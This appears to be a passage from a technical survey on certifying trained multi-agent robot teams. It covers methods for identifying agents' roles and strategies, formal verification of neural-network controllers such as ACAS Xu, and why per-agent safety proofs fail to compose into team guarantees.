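A certificate for a trained team should specify the exact version of every policy, the number of agents, each agent's role, and the range of opponents, if any, because changing any of these creates a different system. For example, if a fleet has five drones with different roles and three software versions are in use for each role, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible teams. Proving a property for each of the three teams whose members all run the same version covers only 3 of the 243.

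The proof does not carry over to a new partner because the partner changes which states the team can reach. The verifier may have skipped checking what robot 1 would do in some region because it had shown that robots 1 and 2 never enter it. A new robot 2 can lead robot 1 there. Many of the failures in these experiments were failures to make progress, such as waiting at the wrong pot, so they would violate a deadline sooner than a ban on collisions. But the cooks trained by self-play also kept walking into people, so safety properties need to be rechecked too.

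Testing a team with more partners gives stronger evidence that it will work with new ones, but an average over 30 unfamiliar partners is a poor guide to how the team will do with another, especially one trained to make it fail. A proof can cover partners that do not exist yet if it assumes only a stated limit on their behavior. Stone and colleagues allowed for infinitely many possible teammates by stating such a limit, for example that none moves faster than 2 meters per second. A proof that assumes only this speed limit still holds when a partner is replaced by another that obeys it, and engineers can check a new robot's speed without knowing how it was trained.

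## Finding out what roles and strategies a trained team uses

Engineers have to find out what role each agent plays before they can list the roles in a certificate, and the reward does not show this. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents that each earned a reward for reaching any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar returns, even though two of the three agents behaved differently in the second run.

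Researchers usually identify a trained team's strategies by watching it, though other methods depend less on human observation. In *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Berman and Gal (2026) simulated 16 magnetic micro-robots swimming against pulsing blood flow, with rewards for progress, energy efficiency and smooth movement. In recordings of the trained swarm, they saw three behaviors that were not specified in the reward: formations that lowered the flow's peak speed, a ratchet that used flow reversals, and individual approaches near the finish. They then measured how far the swarm spread along and across the tube. As with OpenAI's hide-and-seek statistics, people had to notice the behavior before they knew what to measure.

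| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory clustering | Recorded states and actions | Compress each recording into a short code from which a network can reproduce the actions | Groups of similar games, for the team and for each agent |
| Policy distance | The agents' networks and recorded observations | Compare the networks' responses to the same observations | A number for each pair of agents and one for the team |
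| Named concepts | A list of concepts, with their true values during training | Train the network to act on its own estimates of the concepts | Readable estimates that a tester can overwrite |
| Shapley values | The trained agents, a simulator and the team's reward | Compare rewards with and without each agent | Each agent's share of the team's reward |
| Agent Response Map | A trained network and one moment of a simulation | Compute the network's output for every point in space | A map of actions or expected rewards |

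A good description of a team should predict how the team behaves in situations that were not used to write the description. Few of these methods have passed a strict test of this.

### Grouping recorded games

The program of Omidshafiei and colleagues needs only recordings, without rewards or access to the networks. It gives each recording a code z for the whole team and a code zᵢ for each agent. A second network then has to reproduce agent i's actions from the state s and the code zᵢ. Training maximizes

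E[Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ)] − β · (D_agents + D_team), summed over steps and agents

D_agents measures how far the agents' codes differ from those predicted from the team's code, and D_team measures how far the team codes differ from a simple distribution with several clusters. The constant β sets the weight of both. Games with similar behavior therefore tend to receive similar codes.

In one test, two agents earned a reward if both went to place A or if they split between A and B, but not if both went to B. Across 50 training runs, each agent sometimes learned to go to A and sometimes to B. The program found three groups of joint behavior rather than four, the number of possible combinations, so it had detected how the agents' choices were related. It also showed that in one run the team's strategy kept changing because a single agent kept switching.

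The researchers then mixed 400 recordings from four published stages of hide-and-seek, from chasing to ramp defense. The program sorted them into groups that matched OpenAI's labels well, without having seen those labels. But the recordings did not include box surfing, the stage that nobody expected, so the test shows only that the program can recover distinctions people had already made.

A predictor given only the team codes from the hill game tried to sort games left out of its training into five classes. It was right 54% of the time for how far apart the agents ended up and 61% of the time for their total reward, compared with 20% for random guessing. Because each code summarizes a whole game, including the ending, these figures measure how much information survives the compression, not how well the code can forecast what a team will do next.

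### Measuring how differently agents act

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare the policies directly. The distance between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = average of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over recorded observations o

W₂, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one agent's distribution of actions into the other's. If each agent always chooses a single action, it is simply the distance between the two actions. The average includes the observations of every agent, so it compares what agent 1 and agent 2 would each do in the other's place. The score for a team of n agents is the mean over all pairs:

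SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs i < j

In one task, four agents sit in a rowboat, two on each side, and have to turn it. The best team pushes with force +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Of the six pairs of agents, four sit on opposite sides and have distance 2, while two sit on the same side and have distance 0. The score is the average distance, (4 · 2 + 2 · 0) / 6 = 1.33. Teams held at this score during training earned more reward than teams held at 0.5 or 2.

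The score measures how different the agents are but does not describe their roles. It can also miss roles altogether. When two robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap, a team with one shared network did as well as a team with separate networks. The shared network gave the two robots different commands because their observations differed, yet its score is 0 by definition. The team with separate networks coped better when the researchers added noise to the observations.

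An experiment with wind gives the best evidence that the diversity score provides information that the reward doesn't. Two agents had to fly north together, and one could shield the other from a headwind. With separate networks, they learned to fly one behind the other when the wind blew. After the wind stopped, their reward returned to its earlier level, but the diversity score showed that they had kept the formation. When the wind came back, they earned the maximum reward at once. However, the agents had already experienced this wind, and the score doesn't measure how they would behave in new situations. Bettini and colleagues deliberately calculate it using only observations from ordinary runs, because a policy's response to an unfamiliar observation may be meaningless.

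### Roles and concepts built in during training

Designers can also build roles into a team instead of looking for them afterward, as two methods from 2020 do. ROMA computes a role vector for each agent from its observations and uses it to generate the weights of the agent's policy. Extra training terms encourage roles that differ between agents and that an observer could recognize from behavior. RODE groups actions by their effects and makes each group a role. Every few steps, a selector gives each agent a role, and the agent can then choose only actions in that group.

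An agent cannot attack while it holds a RODE role that has no attack action. A cluster of past games gives no such guarantee, because the next game may fall outside it. But people still have to work out what a ROMA vector means, and RODE's list of permitted actions does not explain how an agent will use them. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that methods of this kind aim to improve performance rather than to explain behavior.

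Concept networks build in words that people already use. One part of the network turns the observation o into estimates ĉ of named concepts, such as a teammate's position, and the other part chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training adds the errors in the estimates to the usual loss:

L = L_reward + λ · Σ error(cⱼ, ĉⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the true value of concept j, which the simulator supplies. After training, a tester can overwrite an estimate and see how the reward changes.

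*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports this test on ten policies for a cooking game. In one team, the first cook brought tomatoes to the pot and the second carried dishes. Their reward collapsed when the tester overwrote all of each cook's estimates about the other. In another team, the cooks worked separately, and the same change had no effect. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating pair depended almost entirely on which way the partner was facing. The result was the same with replacement values taken from real games, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause the drop. Agents trained without this concept came to depend on whether the partner was holding soup. Such reliance on a single cue helps explain why trained teams fail with new partners.

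In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained two simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag, then ran the same network on real robots and corrected some of its concepts during play.

| Concepts corrected | Games won in simulation | Games won by real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |
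| Opponents' orientation and position | 78% | 80% |
| All except the opponents' strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All except orientation and position | 84% | 20% |

The jump from 25% to 95% shows that the part of the network that chose actions still worked on real robots, but the part that estimated the concepts did not. Partial corrections are harder to interpret, because the real robots won 60% of games with four concepts corrected but 80% with only two of those four corrected. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that some corrections made the network's estimate of the opponents' strategy worse. But each test had only 20 real games, so the difference between 60% and 80% is four games, and the difference between 25% and 20% is one game.

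A network without concepts won 35% of its real games, more than the uncorrected concept network, so it would look better to anyone who compared only win rates. It won by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

Concept names can also mislead. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses concept leakage, in which a network bypasses the named concepts. For example, small variations in an estimated distance might carry information about something else. The paper's method lets the network find its concepts during training, so nobody has to list them beforehand, but people must then work out what they mean.

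### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. If v(S) is what a group S earns by itself, member i of a team of n receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over groups S without i

This is the amount that i adds when the members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose robot 1 brings parcels to the warehouse doorway, and either robot 2 or robot 3 can carry them on. A group delivers 12 parcels per shift if it includes robot 1 and at least one of the others; otherwise it delivers none.

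| Order of joining | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Robots 2 and 3 receive equal credit even if robot 2 does all the carrying and robot 3 stays parked as a reserve. The values therefore measure how much the team could lose, not which robot does what.

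*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) estimated these values for six agents harvesting apples. One agent scored close to zero. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as expected from its score. This test differed only slightly from the original calculation, which had already simulated games in which that agent stood still.

The values also depend on what replaces a missing agent. In the harvesting game, they differed by 73 reward units on average depending on whether the absent agent did nothing or copied a random teammate's actions. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that the values cannot explain a single game or action, because they are averages over many games.

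The number of groups doubles with each added agent, so *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that needs less computation. At each step, a copy of the simulation runs with one agent doing nothing, and the program records how much the team's reward falls at that step. The average drops correlated strongly with Shapley values in foraging and warehouse games. In the relay, however, only the robot that reaches the loading door triggers a reward, so Robot 1 would score 0 even though the team would deliver nothing without it.

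### The Agent Response Map

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the same calculation can divide credit among the parts of an agent's input. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a first step in explaining why simulated prey form groups. Predators gain 1 point for touching prey, and the prey lose 1. Both receive a small penalty for turning and accelerating, and no part of the reward depends on grouping. Yet the trained prey gather and move in the same direction when predators are near.

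The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how a prey turned. The researchers then retrained the prey without their neighbors' headings and found that they still lined up, but prey retrained without relative positions no longer coordinated.

The second step is the map itself. The program freezes the simulation at time t and places a virtual prey at a point x. It works out what a prey would observe there and feeds this observation o(x, t) into the trained network:

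map(x, t) = π(o(x, t))

The real agents cannot see the virtual prey, so they do not react to it. Repeating this at every point maps how a prey would turn there. The program can also map the critic's estimate of future reward.

The turning map showed a sharp line along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to which predator is nearest. Prey on opposite sides of the line turned in different directions, and prey gathered on the line and moved along it. Mi and colleagues conclude that the prey have learned to use this boundary as a target. A simpler rule could also explain the pattern. If a prey always flees the nearest predator, it will turn back after crossing the line because another predator is now nearest.

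The paper offers two measurements in support of the map. The first, how abruptly the mapped action changes from point to point, was about 40 at the boundary and below 5 elsewhere. This is weak evidence because the network receives the predators in order of distance, so two of them swap places in the input when the virtual prey crosses the boundary. Even an untrained network might show a jump there.

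The second measurement tracks the real prey. They settled about 0.05 from the boundary, compared with about 0.10 for three older rule-based models of flocking. They strayed when the predators moved and returned within 30 seconds after the predators stopped. They also returned after a sudden push. The pattern held for four ratios of predator speed to prey speed. So the claim that prey return to the boundary predicts their behavior under several disturbances. Neither measurement shows how accurately the map predicts individual turns in situations that weren't used to draw it.

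The researchers also applied the map to robots that have to fill a shape, such as a star or the letter B. At first, the critic gave high values to the empty middle of the shape. As robots filled the middle, the highest values moved to the edge. This pattern is less of a discovery because the reward already required robots to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and explore empty areas. The map shows where the critic assigns high values, but the robots may not go there because the critic does not choose their actions.

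### Wrong explanations and their uses

The retraining experiment showed that the prey do not need to see their neighbors' headings to line up, although an observer could reasonably conclude that they copy those headings, as simulated flocks often do.

Measurements can mislead in the same way. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* scores how much one pursuer's actions influence those of its teammates. The score rose slightly for slow pursuers that ignored their teammates and ran straight at their target, an effect the work calls phantom coordination. A likely cause is that all the pursuers were reacting to the same target, which made their movements look connected.

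Defenders of these methods can reply that an incomplete description can still be useful. Overwriting concepts showed that a team depended on a single cue, and Shapley values showed that an agent contributed nothing. Both findings suggest properties to check, for example that the cooks still deliver a soup before a deadline when one of them misjudges which way the other is facing.

A wrong description also does little harm if engineers use it only to decide what to verify. Suppose a clustering program's output suggests that robot 2 never leaves the far side of the doorway. A sound verifier checks this claim against the policies themselves and will not confirm it if it is false. The engineers lose some time, but the verifier may return a counterexample.

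Strategies missing from every description are more dangerous. A list of concepts written for hide-and-seek before training would surely have included boxes, ramps and walls, but not a seeker riding on a box.

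## Proofs about a single neural network, 2017 to 2026

A verifier covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to try, so it does not need a list of a policy's strategies. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had first computed a table of the best action in each situation, but it took more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers with little memory. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

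Each network receives the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score marks the best advisory. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every possible input because the inputs vary continuously.

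### Why exact proofs are hard

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute

ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

A ReLU is active if it passes on a positive input unchanged, and inactive if it outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are active, the network becomes linear, and a standard method called linear programming quickly determines whether any input with this pattern violates the property. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

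No known method avoids this growth for every network, because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, with a few extra ReLUs to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Its output can reach 1 exactly when some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, and every known algorithm for finding out whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as the formula problem (NP-hard) and that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network once.

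Reluplex usually avoids the worst case. It starts with trial values that may break some of the network's equations and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times without success. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and a ReLU whose input can no longer be negative needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

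| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
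| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore reveal a badly chosen property as well as a bad policy. Katz and colleagues also used rounded computer arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this does not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

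### Bounds and cases

A cheaper method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, demonstrate it on a small recurrent network, which has a memory because its output feeds into its next step. At every step, the network receives two new numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

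y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0

Suppose the output z must not exceed 2. y₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and y₂ from 0 to 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1. These intervals allow z to grow by 1 at every step, reaching 3 at the third. The verifier can therefore confirm the limit for two steps, after which it must return "unknown".

In fact z is always 0. The intervals combine the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, but no single input produces both. When y₁ is 1, x₁ must be 0 and x₂ must be 1, so y₂ is also 1. Splitting into cases recovers this connection. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂, and only y₁ needs two cases:

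- if x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁
- if x₂ < x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = 0 − (x₁ + x₂)

Neither can be positive, so z never rises above 0.

Linear bounds are a compromise between intervals and exact cases. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and so keep some of the connection between units. For a between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is at most (a + 1)/2, which gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = ½ − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ ½

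| Step | Intervals | Linear bounds | Exact output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 |

The linear bounds prove the limit of 2 for four steps without any splitting. The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute the bounds, split only the cases that remain undecided, and process many cases at once on graphics processors.

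Hosseini and colleagues' method, which also handles several agents with memory, can in principle determine whether any property over a fixed number of steps holds, provided that the networks and the environment are both piecewise linear. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every property that has no time limit. Some of these properties are still easy to prove. In the example, if z is 0 before a step, it is also 0 afterward, so it stays 0 forever. A set of states that a system can never leave is called an inductive invariant, and their program searches for such sets.

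### From one decision to a whole flight

Turning right when an intruder comes from the left is sensible, but it does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the ACAS Xu properties sanity checks for this reason. A proof of safety over time has to treat the network and the moving aircraft as one neural feedback loop. In a common form, the state changes according to

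xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ · (F(xₜ) + B · u(xₜ) + ε)

Here F describes the physics, u is the network's command, B translates commands into changes of state, ε is a disturbance within known limits, and δ is the length of a step. Forward reachability computes the reachable set one step at a time, starting from all permitted initial states.

Julian and Kochenderfer applied this to VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS X. Its nine networks advise pilots to climb, descend or do nothing. They divided the possible situations into 653,600 small cells and used a verifier to find which advisories the networks could issue in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time in total. They then assumed that the networks could issue any of a cell's advisories at any point in it, and marked every cell that the aircraft could enter within the next second.

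The calculation began 40 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation. After that moment, they had to stay at least 100 feet apart vertically. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later without including a near collision, so the proof holds for all later times. It assumes the intruder flies level, and it depends on how the pilot responds.

| Assumption about the pilot | Result |
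|---|---|
| Accelerates as advised | Safe, at least 390 feet apart when horizontal separation ends |
| Acceleration differs by up to 5 ft/s² | Safe, at least 101 feet apart |
| Acceleration differs by up to 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| Reacts up to three seconds late | No proof |
| Reacts up to three seconds late, with a rule against repeated reversals of advice | Safe |

The late-reacting pilot exposed a flaw. If the intruder is slightly higher, the network advises a descent, but a pilot still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and this can happen repeatedly. Each advisory is reasonable on its own, so checking single decisions would not reveal the problem.

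A second system, HorizontalCAS, gives turning advice. Its verification took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, and the proof failed when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft it was approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that maneuvers at least as well as the other aircraft, because it could chase that aircraft into a collision.

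### How errors accumulate

Reachability tools can lose precision at every step, even when the real system is stable. Suppose that a robot starts up to 10 cm to the left or right of a line, and that its network always steers it halfway back:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ/2

After one step, the robot is at most 5 cm from the line, and after three steps at most 1.25 cm. A tool that bounds the position and the correction separately gets a position between −10 and 10 cm and a correction between −5 and 5 cm, which add up to a range of −15 to 15 cm. After three steps the range is about −34 to 34 cm, because the separate bounds include the case where a robot on the right steers further right.

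In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) distinguish two ways of carrying sets forward. Concrete reachability draws a new box around the reachable states at every step, which is fast but loses the connections between steps and between variables. Symbolic reachability keeps later states as expressions of the starting state. In the robot's case, x₃ = x₀/8 immediately gives the correct range. The expressions grow with the number of steps, so their program, CLIPPER, uses concrete reachability by default and switches to symbolic reachability for the steps where a proof fails.

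The shape of the sets matters too. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. After ten turns, with a new box drawn after each, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown. This is a particular problem for vehicles, whose equations of motion rotate with their heading.

### Working backward from a collision

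Backward reachability starts with the unsafe states and asks which earlier states could lead to them. Suppose that the robot's wheels can slip by up to 2 cm in either direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/2 + ε, with ε between −2 and 2

A shelf stands 20 cm to the right of the line. From 36 cm or more to the right, the robot may hit the shelf on the next step, since 36/2 + 2 = 20. From 44 cm or more, it must hit the shelf, since even the largest slip to the left leaves it at 44/2 − 2 = 20. To prove that a robot avoids something, a verifier has to exclude every state from which the robot *may* reach it. To prove that a robot reaches a goal, the verifier can count only states from which the robot *must* reach it. The verifier can safely overestimate the "may" set and underestimate the "must" set, but not the reverse.

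Working backward from a network's outputs to its inputs is difficult because many inputs give the same output. A ReLU, for example, outputs 0 for every negative input. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the whole area in which the system may operate, compute a box around the possible earlier states, and repeat the calculation inside that box. For a model of an aircraft's orientation, repeating the calculation made the box about 200 times smaller.

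FABRIC uses forward analysis for most of a run and backward analysis for the last few steps, then checks how the resulting sets overlap. For the largest car controller, which had one layer of 1,000 neurons, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to verify 50 steps. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe area. Forward analysis proves both properties at once, so FABRIC was more than seven times faster for either proof alone but less than four times faster for both together. For the aircraft model and a simpler cart, the two FABRIC proofs together took longer than forward analysis.

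### What the tools can handle in 2026

A July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts methods by whether their guarantees are absolute or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many steps, and how strong the guarantees are. Only three of the methods in its main table cover many steps. The survey also describes a newer kind of analysis that maps all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action, instead of stopping at one counterexample. Engineers can use such a map to see where to collect more training data or block the policy's actions.

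Exact maps are slow, as the survey's benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance policy shows.

| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, is about 21,000 times faster than the exact one, but it misses almost a tenth of the unsafe region. An engineer can use its map to find problems but cannot treat the remaining inputs as safe. PREMAP is already about 500 times faster without any error, so most of the speed comes from giving up complete coverage rather than from relying on probability. The map also covers only single decisions, so it would not show the repeated reversals that Julian and Kochenderfer found.

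Marzari and colleagues note that methods for verifying behavior over many steps lack standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP, a competition for neural-network controllers, provides one set of tasks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 of these tasks. For four tasks, sampled runs indicated that the specification was false. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call such a search for violations falsification. The other eight tasks show what the two most successful tools could prove.

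| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
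| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools proved a specification for a system with more than six state variables. Size is not the only obstacle, since the docking task has only four. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and navigation tasks, probably because it can use slanted shapes, while CLIPPER uses upright boxes. All these results are for discrete-time versions of the tasks, so they do not cover what happens between steps.

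The networks that teams use raise further problems. Attention, which lets a policy handle any number of neighbors, is not made of straight-line pieces, so many exact methods cannot represent it. Policies with memory are difficult because verifying them requires knowing which memory states can occur. Marzari and colleagues warn that standard bounds include impossible states, just as the intervals allowed z to reach 3. Their definition of verification for teams checks each agent's policy separately, so it has the same problem.

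## Why proofs about each agent do not add up to a proof about the team

The tools in the previous section verify one network at a time. Running them once per agent and combining the results can verify that a team obeys a speed limit, but it fails for many of the requirements that matter most in a team, such as the requirement that two robots never collide.

### Two robots at a doorway

The smallest example comes from Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. In the warehouse, this could be two robots on opposite sides of a doorway that is one cell wide, where 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait":

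Safe = {(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)}

Suppose one engineer proves that robot 1 can enter safely if its partner waits, and a colleague proves the same for robot 2. Both proofs are correct, but neither robot waits, so when the two meet, both enter and collide.

This could easily happen with trained robots. If the two share one set of weights, have no index numbers and see mirror images of the same scene, a deterministic policy gives both the same action, so they either collide or both stand still.

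*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes an earlier version that makes the logical error easier to see. The team's state is a pair of bits, each agent sees only its own bit, and (1, 1) is again unsafe. If a verifier accepts a value for one agent whenever *some* team state with that value is safe, it accepts 1 for both agents, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are safe, and so allows (1, 1). Requiring *every* team state with that value to be safe is sound, but the verifier then accepts only 0 for each agent.

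The sound test rules out useful actions. In the example from Adalat and colleagues, it excludes (1, 0), which gives the team its highest reward. At the doorway, it allows both robots only to wait.

The underlying mathematics is old. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a similar result for software agents that pool their abilities and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

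### When individual proofs are enough

Let Rᵢ(s) be the set of actions that the proof about agent i permits in state s. The agents choose separately, so the team may take any combination of permitted actions. The individual proofs are enough if every such combination is safe:

R₁(s) × R₂(s) × … × Rₙ(s) ⊆ Safe(s), in every state s that the team can reach

Adalat and colleagues call the product on the left a local action rectangle, because with two agents it forms a rectangle in the table of joint actions. A joint action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to also has a suitable rectangle. Their program finds these states by starting with all states that don't break a requirement and removing those without a suitable rectangle until no more can be removed. If the starting state is still in the set, the team can never leave the set, so it is an inductive invariant. Each agent must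 also be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

At the doorway, any rectangle that contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains the unsafe joint action (1, 1). The largest safe rectangles are therefore {0, 1} × {0}, which gives robot 1 the right of way, and {0} × {0, 1}, which gives it to robot 2. Somebody has to choose one, because neither robot's network determines which to use. As the team grows, a safe rectangle leaves out more of the safe joint actions. If five robots surround a doorway that only one can enter, 6 of the 32 joint actions are safe, but no safe rectangle contains more than 2 of them.

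Proofs about pairs of agents have the same weakness. If a lift can carry two robots but not three, a proof that every pair can use it safely does not show that all three can use it at once.

A verifier can avoid rectangles by running all the networks on the same state and checking the joint action they actually choose. But that is already a proof about the team, and the verifier has to handle the team's joint states.

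### Two robots that both give way

Now suppose that each robot waits until the other has gone through the doorway and then follows. An engineer can prove that robot 1 eventually goes through if robot 2 does, and that robot 2 eventually goes through if robot 1 does. These two proofs do not imply that either robot goes through, and both wait forever.

Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, uses two programs that wait for each other in this way to show that a natural rule of proof is unsound. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G as long as A holds". Arguments built from such statements are known as assume-guarantee reasoning. The rule is:

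from ⟨P₂⟩ robot 1 ⟨P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁⟩ robot 2 ⟨P₂⟩, conclude that the two robots together guarantee P₁ and P₂

Here P₁ is "robot 1 eventually goes through" and P₂ is "robot 2 eventually goes through". Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false.

The same form of argument can give a correct result for a safety property. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) considers two processes that start at 0 and keep copying each other's value. Each stays at 0 as long as the other does, and it follows that both stay at 0 forever. Each also eventually reaches 1 if the other does, but neither ever does. The safety argument works because a safety violation happens at a particular moment. The first process to leave 0 would do so while the other was still at 0, and the individual proofs rule this out. Never reaching 1, which Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission, doesn't happen at a particular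 moment, so the individual proofs can't rule it out in the same way.

A deadline turns the robots' promise to go through the doorway into a safety property, but it doesn't get them through. Suppose each robot must be through by step 20. Robot 1's proof must then show that it meets this deadline as long as robot 2 has not missed its own by step 19. The proof fails because robot 2 can still be waiting at step 19 without having missed its deadline. The engineers get a counterexample in which neither robot moves, which is much better than a false guarantee.

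### Promises that depend on each other

Circular arguments can also fail for safety properties. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a simple example in which both components can do anything and both make the same promise. Suppose the promise is "the robots never collide". Any robot, even one driving at full speed with a broken camera, satisfies this promise if we assume that the robots never collide. The unrestricted rule would therefore certify any two robots as collision-free.

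One repair that Rushby discusses lets a component's promise up to step t + 1 rely on the other's promise only up to step t. A proof for robot 1 would then have to show that if there has been no collision so far, there will be none at the next step. No proof can show this while robot 2 is free to drive into robot 1, so the false proof fails.

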